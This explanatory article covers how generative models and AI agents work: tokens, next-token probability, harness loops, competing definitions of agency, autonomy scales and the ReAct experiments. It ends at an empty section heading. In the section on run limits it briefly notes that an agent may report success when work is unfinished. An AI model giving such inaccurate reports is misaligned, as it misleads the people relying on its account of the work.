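# Agentic AI and Generative Models: Reasoning, Planning, Adaptation, and Their Use in Cyber Attack and Defence

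## What a generative model does and what an agent adds

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, code, images or other content in response to an input. An agent, or agentic system, puts such a model inside other software so that it can pursue a goal over several steps. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the result helps determine the next action. Chatbots made generative models familiar after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Many people have encountered agents as coding assistants that edit files and run programs, and both attackers and defenders of computer systems now use agents. Writers agree on how generative models and agents work, but not on exactly where one ends and the other begins.

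### Text, one token at a time

Most agents run on a large language model, which handles text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) gives "apple" as one token and "un", "believ", "able" as three. Developers fix the full list of tokens, the vocabulary, before they train the model. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a body of text, replaces it with a new symbol, and repeats. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) uses the string abcababc as an example. The most common pair is ab, which becomes d and shortens the string to dcddc. Then dc becomes e, which leaves ede. On English text, the same procedure expands an initial set of roughly a hundred characters into a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens, in which the most common words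 are single tokens.

Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary: how likely each one is to come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these next-token probabilities, each conditioned on everything before it:

P(x₁, x₂, …, x_L) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

The upright bar means "given". *Discrete Diffusion Models for Language Generation* (2025) uses the example "The cat sleeps". The formula multiplies the probability of "The" by the probability of "cat" given "The", and by the probability of "sleeps" given "The cat". If these probabilities were 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1, the sentence would have a probability of 0.001.

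To produce text, the software picks one next token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence, until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the text. The software can always pick the most likely token, or it can sample, which means drawing a token at random while favouring the more likely ones (*AdaSD*, 2025). Sampling is one reason the same question can get different answers. Some newer language models, called diffusion models, work on a whole block of text at once, but next-token models still dominated when Baptista and colleagues wrote in January 2026.

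A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it uses to turn a sequence into probabilities. Training adjusts them until the predictions fit a very large body of text, about 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3 models. Later rounds of training reward outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. In ordinary use the parameters stay fixed, so anything particular to a request has to reach the model through its context, the text it can read when it produces its next output. The context window is the maximum length of the context, and it must hold both the input and the output. One Llama 2 model had a window of 4,096 tokens, at most several pages of text, and later Llama models can take 128,000.

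### Why one answer cannot check itself

The formula above has no term for truth. A token gets a high probability because training made it a likely continuation, and for many questions the likely continuation is also the right answer. When it isn't, the wrong answer is just as fluent. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that such errors persist because training and the usual tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. On an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a guess with a one-in-five chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero.

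It helps with some of this to have the model generate intermediate steps, called reasoning or a chain of thought, before its final answer, and developers now train models to do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it drowns. A model without reasoning answers "sugar cube". A reasoning model checks a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the riddle and answers "coffee bean".

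The riddle contains everything this comparison needs. But whether a piece of code crashes depends on the machine that runs it, the other programs installed there, and files that the context may not contain. A model can generate a thousand more tokens about the code and still only predict what will happen.

### The parts of an agent

An agent gets the missing evidence by acting and adding the result to the context. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) identifies the ability to act, with direct effects on connected systems, as the important difference between agents and earlier generative models.

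An agent needs a goal, which a user normally states in plain language, and tools, such as a search engine, a file editor or a command line. A language model can only output tokens, so to use a tool, it outputs a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the tool and supplies the inputs. In Liu's example, the call names a search tool and gives the query "quasi-complete local ring". Other software recognises the call, runs the literature search and appends the results to the context, and the model continues generating from there.

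That other software is the harness, which some writers call scaffolding. According to Liu, the most popular definition is agent = model + harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) gives a stricter definition that requires four things while the task is running: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of what enters and leaves the context; and control mechanisms such as limits and checks. Permissions are one of these control mechanisms. In Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, a user can block a tool or require approval before it runs. If the harness refuses a call, the model receives the refusal as the tool's result and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it cannot proceed.

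The loop connects the agent's other parts. Researchers tested alternating between reasoning and acting in the ReAct experiments of 2022, and current products use much the same cycle. The version below combines the six-phase loop in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) with Anthropic's documentation and Bolin's description of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026). The harness performs every step except the generation in step 2.

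1. Put the goal, the standing instructions, the descriptions of the tools and any saved notes into the context.
2. Send the context to the model, which generates an output.
3. If the output contains no tool call, deliver it to the user as the final answer and stop.
4. If it contains a tool call, check the call against the permissions, run it or refuse it, and append the call and its result to the context.
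5. If the context is close to its maximum length, replace the older part with a summary.
6. If the run has reached its limit on steps or money, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2.

An agent that has no tools and is limited to one pass is an ordinary generative model. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a single model call this way, as the limiting case of an agent.

Step 4 makes the context longer on every pass, and Codex sends the whole history again with each call. If every step added 1,000 tokens, a run of ten steps would send 55,000 tokens in total and a run of a hundred steps about five million. Bolin explains that the service can avoid most of the extra computation by reusing earlier results, as long as the old part of the text stays exactly the same. The context window still fills up, and summarising the history frees space but loses detail. Anthropic warns that instructions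 from early in a session may be lost this way.

A related limit is that a new session starts with none of the previous conversation in its context. The harness can provide memory by storing notes in a file and loading them in the next session. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code starts each session by loading the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its notes file, whichever comes first.

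A run normally ends at step 3, when the model produces a message with no tool call. But the model may produce that message, and even report success, when the work is unfinished. It may also never produce one. Anthropic notes that an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase" can run for a long time. Developers therefore also set the limits in step 6. A run can still exceed its budget, because Claude Code gets the cost of a response only after the response arrives.

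### A program that fails its tests

Programmers write tests, small programs that run code on known inputs and check whether the output is correct. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, three tests fail for a file called auth.ts.

With a generative model alone, the user pastes the file and the error messages into a chat window and asks for a correction. The model generates a new version of the file. Its output may also include a claim that the tests should now pass, but no code has run. To check, the user copies the code back and runs the tests. If one still fails, the user can paste in the new error and ask again, doing by hand what the harness does in an agent.

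A user gives an agent the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". On the first pass, the model requests a test run, and the harness reports three failing tests. On the second, the model requests the contents of the file and its tests. On the third, it edits the file and reruns the tests, and all three pass. On the fourth, it outputs a short message with no tool call, which ends the loop. If one test had still failed after the edit, the harness would have added the new error to the model's context before the model generated its next edit. If the user had set a limit of two passes, the harness would have stopped the run before any edit.

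Both cases can use the same model with the same parameters. But the text to the right of the bar in the formula changes, because the agent's second attempt is conditioned on the result of the first.

Coding suits agents unusually well because test results are clear. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls such results "ground truth" from the environment, but says human review remains crucial because code can pass its tests and still not fit the wider system. The same guide warns that errors can compound over a long run. If a task takes 100 independent steps, each with a 99% chance of success, and no errors are corrected, the whole task succeeds only about 37% of the time. An agent can improve on that only by noticing its mistakes, which depends on how good its checks are.

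Mathematics written in ordinary language has no test suite, so a harness may need a second model call to check it. Liu describes Rethlas, a system in which one agent writes a proof and another, starting from a fresh context, referees it until it reports no critical errors or gaps. On one combinatorics problem, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave an incomplete answer in its web interface at the strongest setting, but found a counterexample inside Rethlas in just under five hours. This is one of a few results Liu selected from systems Liu helped build, so it is decent evidence that a harness can matter but not a reliable measure of its average effect.

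### Terms from computer security

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program, or in the way an organisation has set it up, that someone can abuse. An exploit is a working way to abuse the flaw, and a patch is a change that removes it. Finding vulnerabilities is a dual-use skill, meaning that it can be used to harm or to protect. Once a vulnerability is found, an attacker needs one exploit, whereas a defender needs a patch and has to install it on every affected machine.

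An intrusion is an unauthorised entry into a computer system, and investigators usually describe it in stages. The attackers first gather information about the target (reconnaissance), then gain a foothold (initial access), for instance with a stolen password. Next they try to obtain wider rights on the machine (privilege escalation) and to reach other machines on the same network (lateral movement). Finally, they copy data out (exfiltration) or disrupt the systems they have reached. In practice, attackers skip stages and often return to an earlier one when something fails.

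On the defending side, a team called the security operations centre watches an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and responds to intrusions. These teams are short of people. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) puts the worldwide shortage of security workers at nearly four million and gives it as one reason organisations are adopting AI tools quickly.

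An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers. People reach a closed model through a service, where the developer can watch for misuse and cut off accounts. The developer of an open-weight model loses that control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall such a model after release, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run it where no one is monitoring. The report also describes significant benefits for research and business, particularly for groups with little money. In July 2026, Casper and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability.

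Lazer and colleagues point out that security work is a sequence of decisions against an opponent who reacts, so a plan fixed at the start soon goes out of date. An agent's loop therefore suits both sides. An attacker's agent can look for another way in when one is blocked, and a defender's agent can use an alert to start tracking an intruder from machine to machine.

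## How the line between generative and agentic systems is drawn

Almost any definition of an agent includes a model that chooses actions over several steps and uses the result of each to choose the next. People agree much less about systems that don't meet that description. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition, even among the leading companies. OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic requires the language model to direct its own process and its use of tools. Taken literally, OpenAI's wording includes a bank's standing order that pays the rent every month, but Anthropic's excludes it because no model chooses anything.

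### Thermostats and payroll programs

The best-known textbook definition is broader than either. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their book on AI, Russell and Norvig (1995) count as an agent anything that one can view as sensing its surroundings and acting on them. A thermostat qualifies because it reads the temperature and switches the heating on or off, and *Intelligent agents*, Roli's lecture slides based on the book, lists thermostats alongside humans and robots. The chapter's stranger examples include a calculator's square-root function, which perceives keystrokes and acts by displaying a number, and a clock, which perceives nothing. Russell and Norvig made the definition this broad deliberately, because they offered the idea of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems" rather than a way to sort the world into agents and everything else.

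That makes the definition too broad to separate agents from generative models. If a prompt counts as something the system senses and the system's output counts as an action, every generative model is an agent.

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, made this objection about programs in general and proposed a narrower definition. They defined an autonomous agent as part of an environment that it senses and acts on over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", with its actions affecting what it senses later. A payroll program fails this test because its payments do not normally change the data it reads next, and it runs once and then waits for the next call. A spell checker run on a finished document usually fails for the same reasons, while one that corrects text as someone types might pass. The thermostat still passes, since the heating it switches on changes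 the temperature it reads next. Franklin and Graesser accepted this as a consequence of keeping only the essentials in their definition.

Their condition about later sensing also separates the clear cases among language models. A model that answers one prompt fails it, as the payroll program does, because the run ends once the answer goes to a reader. A coding agent meets the condition because its edits to a file change the result of the next test run. But the thermostat has feedback too, and hardly anyone today would call it an agent, because its designer fixed both the goal and the response to every reading.

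Russell and Norvig came close to naming what the thermostat lacks when they called a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. By that definition, a program that looks up every action in a prepared table has no autonomy. Neither does a clock programmed to change by six hours on the day its owner flies to Australia, since it shows the right time only because its maker planned for the trip. They noted that "autonomous" also commonly means "not under the immediate control of a human". Later autonomy scales mostly measure this second meaning, which makes it hard to classify programs that run unattended but make no choices.

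### Degrees and profiles

In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), OpenAI researchers Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues argued that there was no clear line between agents and systems like GPT-4. They wrote instead of "agenticness", which a system can have more or less of. A system is more agentic if it can pursue harder goals, work in more complex environments, cope better with the unexpected, and do so with less supervision. Software that plays any board game expertly, for instance, handles a more complex environment than software that plays only chess. On this account, developers can make a model more agentic by adding capabilities, for example browsing, which helps it adapt, or running code, which helps it work independently. Shavit and colleagues distinguished agenticness from consciousness and self-motivation, and assumed that people would generally set the goals.

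The OECD took a similar approach in February 2026. Its definition of AI agents, as Inria (2026) quotes it, requires only "a degree of autonomy".

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compared seven definitions published between 1995 and 2024 and chose four properties to profile a system, each with levels from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and change an environment. Goal complexity is higher when a system can break a goal into subgoals and balance them against one another. Generality is higher when a system can do more kinds of task.

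The efficacy level combines the size of a system's effects with the place where they happen. The place can be simulated, physical or "mediated", which means that a person has to act on the output before anything changes in the world. Small effects in the physical world earn level 3, and so do moderate effects through people. A system that can only observe gets 0 everywhere. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel then rated four systems:

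| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo chooses its own moves but cannot affect anything outside the game. ChatGPT-3.5 can affect the world only through the people who read its answers. Claude with tools can carry out long sequences of actions and operate other software. The Waymo car can only drive, but it acts on the physical world, where mistakes are hard to undo.

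These profiles are useful for describing systems, but they do not separate generative systems from agentic ones. ChatGPT-3.5 scores higher than AlphaGo on every property except autonomy, even though AlphaGo acts, observes its opponent's reply and acts again, while ChatGPT-3.5 answers and stops. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores one level higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on three of the four properties, but it is a newer and stronger model as well as one with tools, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tools. Rating the same model with and without tools would be a cleaner comparison. The levels are also the two researchers' own judgements, and they say that measuring these properties needs more work.

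### Surveys and scales of autonomy

*Generative to Agentic AI* (Schneider, 2025) contrasts the two kinds of system directly in a table with five rows. Generative AI responds immediately, interacts mostly with its user, does single-step tasks, depends on its training data and follows the user's direction. Agentic AI plans and reflects, interacts with tools and other agents, carries out sequences of actions, collects experience and directs itself towards goals. Schneider treats reasoning and interaction as the two basic differences and says the other three depend heavily on them.

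The table describes the ChatGPT of 2022 and a coding agent of 2026 well, but it fits the systems in between less well, because a system can have one of the two basic features without the other. Schneider also notes that GPT-3, an early generative model, already showed basic reasoning and tool use, so a cross in the table means "little" rather than "none".

Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee (2025), in *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI*, instead distinguish "AI agents" from "agentic AI". An AI agent is a single system that uses tools to perform a well-defined task, while agentic AI consists of several specialised agents that divide up a goal and coordinate their work. By these definitions, Claude operating a computer in a loop is an AI agent but not agentic AI. Schneider uses "agentic AI" for the field that studies agents. Official bodies also disagree about the terms. According to Darous (2026), in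 *Agentic AI*, an article from the French data protection authority, the European Data Protection Supervisor reserves "agentic AI" for coordinated agents, while the French advisory body CIANum proposes one definition for both terms.

The number of agents seems a poor basis for an important distinction, because one agent that can change files on a company's servers can do more harm and more good than five that summarise documents for one another.

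Autonomy scales avoid the vocabulary problem by using numbered levels, but the levels describe different things. Schneider's scale and the one by Lazer and colleagues both start at 0 and describe what the system does. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) starts at 1 and describes what is left for the user to do. The user roles below follow the summary in the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026).

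| Level | Lazer and colleagues | Schneider | Feng and colleagues (user's role) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One request, one response | Classical machine learning on a narrow task | – |
| 1 | Follows explicit instructions in a single step | Generative AI: simple tasks with direct instructions | Operator: directs every action |
| 2 | Uses tools with preset logic | Multi-step tasks with human oversight | Collaborator: plans and works with the agent |
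| 3 | Plans, acts and reflects with little oversight | Complex tasks with occasional guidance | Consultant: supplies expertise and preferences |
| 4 | Plans, acts and learns continuously | Works independently | Approver: permits or refuses risky steps |
| 5 | – | – | Observer: can only monitor |

Lazer and colleagues describe their lowest level, level 0, as deterministic, with "Fixed outputs for fixed inputs". This description fits an ordinary spam filter better than a chatbot that samples its output, because with sampling the input fixes only the probabilities. They assign generative AI to level 0 in their text but list it as an example of level 1 in their table, where it fits better.

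Randomness also doesn't determine whether a system is generative or agentic. A simple thermostat always responds to the same reading in the same way, yet its actions affect what it senses next. A model that samples a different poem for every request receives no feedback from any of them. The useful part of the level 0 row is therefore "Single request-response".

### How the AI Agent Index chose 30 products

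Staufer, Feng and colleagues, in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, needed a rule that they could apply to real products. They used language models to search for candidates, which produced 95, and checked the list against other collections and with two experts on the Chinese industry. To be included, a product had to meet all four of these criteria:

- **Autonomy:** it makes consequential decisions without continuous input from the user.
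- **Goal complexity:** it accepts a high-level task without step-by-step instructions, and can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own.
- **Environmental interaction:** it has write access to a computer, meaning that it can change things there, and it can choose its tools.
- **Generality:** it can handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks.

The product also had to be prominent, meaning that it had at least 10,000 searches or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, that its developer was worth at least $1 billion, or that its developer had joined certain industry groups and safety agreements. It also had to be publicly available, usable without software engineering skills and suitable for general tasks. Thirty products qualified by the cutoff date of December 31, 2025: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks.

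The Index covers only some agents. It excludes GitHub Copilot because that tool is only for coding, but includes Claude Code because it can do general-purpose tasks by writing and running code.

Autonomy is the least reliable of the agency criteria. Staufer and colleagues require level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, where a system performs most tasks independently. They say this corresponds to level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where user and agent plan and work together, but the two levels do not seem to describe the same amount of independence. The minimum of three tool calls is a cruder criterion, but two people checking the same product are more likely to agree on whether it is met.

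### Four borderline systems

A chatbot can search the web in two ways. In the simpler version, the software runs one search on the user's question and the model summarises the results. In the other, the model can search again if the results are incomplete. Shavit and colleagues give a model that revises its queries this way as an example of the benefits of agenticness. Such a model also meets Franklin and Graesser's condition, since each query affects what it reads next.

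Staufer and colleagues separate the ordinary web search in ChatGPT and Claude from browser agents because the search mainly retrieves and summarises information. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) sets a stricter test with three minimum requirements. An agent must have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep a record of the environment's state between interactions. Web search in ChatGPT and Claude seems to fail the first requirement because it leaves the web much as it was.

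The disagreement is about whether reading counts as acting. It seems more informative to call the version that repeats its searches an agent with read-only access, because the result of one step determines the next. A description should separately state what the agent can change. The version that searches only once is a generative model with more text in its context.

The fixed workflow is harder to classify because small changes to it matter. For example, a company's software might send each incoming email to a model for a summary, send the summary to a second model call that labels it urgent or not, and file the result. Program code fixes the order of these steps, so the software is not an agent under Anthropic's definition. If the label also determined whether the software sent a standard reply or forwarded the email to a person, LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents,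 would probably count it as an agent. LangChain's definition, which Bent quotes, requires only that a language model "decide the control flow of an application".

Schneider classes agent-oriented workflows as agentic AI, at level 2. Lazer and colleagues also put multi-step workflows at level 2, but they use the word "agentic" only from level 3. The email system chooses once between two branches that a programmer wrote, and no result comes back to the model. An ordinary spam filter does about as much, so calling the system an agent is a very loose use of the word. Many commercial products combine workflows and agents. The business platforms in the Index are typically workflow builders with agentic actions inside individual steps. Fixed code controls when an agent starts, and the agent then chooses what to do within its step.

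The sources disagree most about whether a reasoning model without tools is agentic. Schneider counts reasoning models as part of agentic AI because they plan, reflect on intermediate steps and can work on a problem for minutes or hours. On ARC, a set of puzzles that most people find simple, raising the reasoning effort from none to high improved performance by more than 35%. But Schneider's longer definition of agentic AI also mentions tasks that require interaction with an environment and elaborate tool use, and a model without tools can do neither.

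A reasoning model can plan, and may plan very well, but it gets no outside evidence about whether the plan works, so it is a generative model under the definition that opened this section. Its reasoning does become part of its context and so affects what it reads next, which seems to meet Franklin and Graesser's condition. But the same is true of every token a language model produces, so counting the context as the environment would make all text generation agentic and the definition as broad as Russell and Norvig's.

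A timer only determines when a run starts. An assistant that reads a calendar and emails a summary every morning at seven can look more independent than a chatbot because nobody prompts it, but it is not an agent if code fixes its steps. Franklin and Graesser discussed a similar case in 1996, a payroll program that "called itself on a certain day of the month". If a model chooses which messages to open, follows up on what they contain and moves a meeting, the assistant is an agent, even if a person has to press a button to start it. It may start each morning with no record of the day before unless the harness saves notes, which matters for Bent's requirement of lasting state.

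A system can be autonomous in one of these two senses without being autonomous in the other. A fixed program that runs unattended leaves its user only to watch, which is the role at the top of Feng and colleagues' scale, but the program makes no choices. The scale is meant for systems that already count as agents, so it cannot be used to determine which systems are agents. Automatic starts still matter for agents because they can reduce human involvement. Staufer and colleagues found business agents that begin work when an email arrives or a database changes, with no human involved while they run. HubSpot's agent builder requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can operate without it.

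### Objections to the distinction

Cases like these support the view that the difference is only one of degree. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher whom Bent quotes, described a "gray zone" between prompting a model once and running an agent that plans and uses tools over many steps. That is right, but people can still set a threshold when it is useful. Bent combines the three minimum requirements with five graded dimensions, and Staufer and colleagues set their threshold at three tool calls, though two or five might also be defensible. Whether the model receives the result of its last action before choosing the next one is a yes-or-no matter at any given step, but how often this happens, how much the system can change and how long it runs without a person are matters of degree.

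Another objection is that sorting models into generative and agentic makes no sense because agency belongs to the whole system. The evidence mostly supports this. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that one model's profile can vary hugely with its tools and surroundings. Franklin and Graesser give the example of a robot with only visual sensors, which stops being an agent in a room without light. Still, the model limits what the surrounding software can achieve. Schneider reports that generative models struggle even with simple browser tasks such as ordering a product from a web shop.

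This matters for safety tests because a test of the model alone can miss what the complete system does. Among the 30 products in the Index, Staufer and colleagues found only four with a system card (a developer's report on capabilities and risks) that covered the agent specifically: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

The chat products people use every day already take actions, so "chatbot" is no longer a reliable name for the generative side. Darous reports that ChatGPT was only a language model when it appeared in November 2022, gained web browsing in March 2023, and began to support a common standard for connecting models to other applications in June 2025. Staufer and colleagues rate ChatGPT's interface from level 1, for ordinary questions and answers, to level 4, for actions on websites. They warn that users may not anticipate which requests will lead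 to real actions.

The distinction still holds, but it applies to a particular use of a product rather than to the product's name. The same person can use a generative system and, minutes later, an agent in the same window. This confuses some users. In a study that Lassiter and Bent describe, some participants hesitated to send a prompt because they could not tell how much the agent would do in response.

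Finally, companies use the word "agent" to sell products. Darous notes that people once called Siri and Alexa "voice assistants", and that similar tools are increasingly called "conversational agents" although they still offer somewhat comparable features. Bent quotes a 1995 warning by Wooldridge and Jennings that "agent" might become "a noise term". This ambiguity also affects statistics. In mid-2025 the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,993 companies, and 62% of respondents said that their organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether each respondent would have counted the email workflow above.

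The best way to classify a product is to check what it does and ignore its label. Staufer and colleagues disregarded advertising when they judged whether products were general-purpose. A buyer can ask which tools a product can use, whether a model or fixed code picks the next step, and which actions need approval, but developers do not always publish the answers. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and ran no experiments, and they found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries in the Index.

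## Reasoning and acting in a loop: the ReAct experiments

The loop that most agents run today goes back to experiments by researchers at Princeton University and Google. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined two methods that researchers had mostly studied separately. Chain-of-thought prompting got a model to write out intermediate steps but gave it no new information as it did so. Other systems had a model choose actions, usually without any written reasoning about the goal. *ReAct* was the first clear statement of the loop as a general method, although a robotics system called Inner Monologue had fed the results of actions back to a model earlier in 2022. Inner Monologue's text mostly restated what the robot could observe and what remained to be done.

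### Thoughts as actions

At each step t, the model receives a context made up of all the observations and actions so far:

c_t = (o₁, a₁, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

The model then chooses the next action a_t from a set A, which might contain "search" and "finish". ReAct widens this set to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible pieces of text. An output from L is called a thought. Unlike an action, a thought changes nothing outside the model. It is added to the context the model uses to choose its next action, so it can still affect that choice.

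The original experiments did not train the model to do this. Yao and colleagues used PaLM-540B, a Google language model, with its parameters fixed, and put a few examples in the prompt in which a person had written down thoughts between actions. One test was ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household. In one published game, the task is to put a clean knife on a countertop, and the ReAct run goes as follows:

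1. A thought divides the task into finding a knife, cleaning it at the sink and putting it on a countertop.
2. Another thought lists the places where a knife might be and picks cabinet 1 as the start.
3. The agent visits six cabinets, three drawers and two countertops, and sees a knife on countertop 2. Six of the cabinets and drawers were closed, and it opened none of them.
4. A thought notes that it has found a knife and needs to take it, and it does.
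5. A thought gives the sink as the next destination. The agent goes there and cleans the knife.
6. A last thought notes that the knife is clean. The agent goes to countertop 1 and puts it down.

Without thoughts, the same model had picked up the knife by its third action, much sooner than with ReAct. But it then tried to clean the knife at a countertop, and the game returned a message that nothing happened. It moved between countertops, repeating the same few commands until the run ended. Its context contained all the information needed to identify the mistake, but no text stating that it should go to the sink next.

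In a third run, modelled on Inner Monologue, the agent's thoughts could only restate the current goal. One was "I need to find a clean knife", and the agent put the unwashed knife on the countertop and then kept trying to put it there again. Thoughts can evidently mislead the model as easily as they can guide it.

### Reasoning only, acting only, and both

Yao and colleagues compared the methods on four tests. HotpotQA has questions that require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, and FEVER has claims that Wikipedia may support, refute or leave open. In these two tests the model received no passages, but methods that allowed actions let it search Wikipedia, look up a word on a page, or finish with an answer. WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million products, where the agent must buy one that meets a customer's description. The table gives the percentage of correct answers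 or successful runs.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 | – | – |
| Reasoning only | 29.4 | 56.3 | – | – |
| Acting only | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |
| Best combination of ReAct and reasoning only | 35.1 | 64.6 | – | – |
| System trained for the test | 67.5 | 89.5 | 37 | 29.1 |

ReAct beat acting only on all four tests, with the largest gain on ALFWorld. The 71% there comes from the best of six prompts, and the average was 57%. Still, even the worst ReAct prompt, at 48%, beat the best acting-only prompt. On WebShop, human experts succeeded 59.6% of the time, well above any of the systems.

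On HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than reasoning only. To find out why, Yao and colleagues read 200 runs, half from each method and half of them failures. Invented facts or thoughts accounted for 56% of the reasoning-only failures and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, compared with 16% for reasoning only. In these errors, the model often repeated the same thoughts and actions. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed searches that returned nothing useful. Searching kept the reasoning factual, but the fixed alternation of thought and action made it less flexible.

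The combination switched between the methods, for example by falling back on reasoning alone when ReAct ran out of steps. Part of its advantage came from generating 21 chains of reasoning and taking the most common answer, a method that by itself scored 33.4 on HotpotQA and 60.4 on FEVER. All of these methods scored far below the best trained systems. The best trained system for HotpotQA had learned from about 140,000 examples, according to *ReAct*, a blog post about the same work (Yao and Cao, 2022), while the ReAct prompt contained six.

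ReAct also did worst of the four basic methods when Yao and colleagues prompted smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 and 62 billion parameters. After they trained those models on 3,000 successful ReAct runs, ReAct did best of the four, and the trained 8-billion-parameter model beat the 62-billion-parameter model prompted with any of the four methods.

A later replication cast doubt on the explanation for these gains. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) changed the example thoughts in the ALFWorld prompt. With GPT-4, success rose from 23.3% to 43.3% when they moved all the thoughts to the start of each example, and to 36.6% when they replaced the thoughts with a stock phrase with no information about the task. Performance fell sharply when the examples came from a different kind of household task. Verma and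 colleagues concluded that the model was mostly copying from similar examples.

Their results show that alternating thoughts and actions was not essential and that the choice of examples mattered a lot. They are weaker evidence that the content of thoughts never matters, because Claude Opus's score, the highest of the four models with the original prompt, fell from 56.6% to 30% with the stock phrase.

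### From the prompt into the model

Training small models on successful runs was an early way to build the method into their parameters instead of relying on the prompt. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, went much further. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

In a simple version of this training, the model generates several attempts at a problem, each with its own intermediate steps, and an automatic check gives 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average score is 0.25, so the correct attempts are 0.75 above average and the others 0.25 below. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. Over many problems, useful habits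 such as checking a calculation become more common, even if nobody has written examples of them.

Developers later trained models in the same way on runs that include tool calls and their results, as OpenAI did with o3 in 2025. How much a model improves can depend heavily on the harness used in training. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes Polar, a system that runs reinforcement learning through existing harnesses. One model gained 22.6 points when trained in Codex but only 0.6 in Qwen Code, its own developer's harness, perhaps because the model already worked well there.

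The "think" tool that Anthropic described for Claude in March 2025 shows this shift from harness to model. The model calls the tool with a piece of text, and the harness adds the text to the log. The tool "does nothing at all", as the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *The "think" tool*, so each call is a ReAct thought written as a tool call.

Anthropic tested the tool with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on simulated customer service. Success on retail tasks rose from 78.3% to 81.2%. On airline tasks, which had more complicated rules, it rose from 37% to 57% when the prompt also contained examples of how to reason about a request. The tool alone helped less, so the examples account for part of the 20-point gain. Anthropic later recommended extended thinking, the model's built-in reasoning, over the tool in most cases.

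How much reasoning helps depends heavily on the task. In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. Schneider reports that GPT-4o, an earlier model without trained reasoning, scored below 10% on these puzzles. The gain of more than 35% from higher reasoning effort was also on ARC. But on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions about academic and professional subjects, reasoning models did only slightly better and used far more computation. Schneider attributes this to the training data, which probably contained similar or even identical questions, so a model could answer by association.

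That seems right for many MMLU questions, but scores also had little room to improve. Schneider describes the test as mostly solved, and most leading models score around 90% even on its harder successor. The early HotpotQA results fit the association account better, because scores there were low, yet reasoning without search, which cannot supply a missing fact, added only 0.7 points.

### One model in different harnesses

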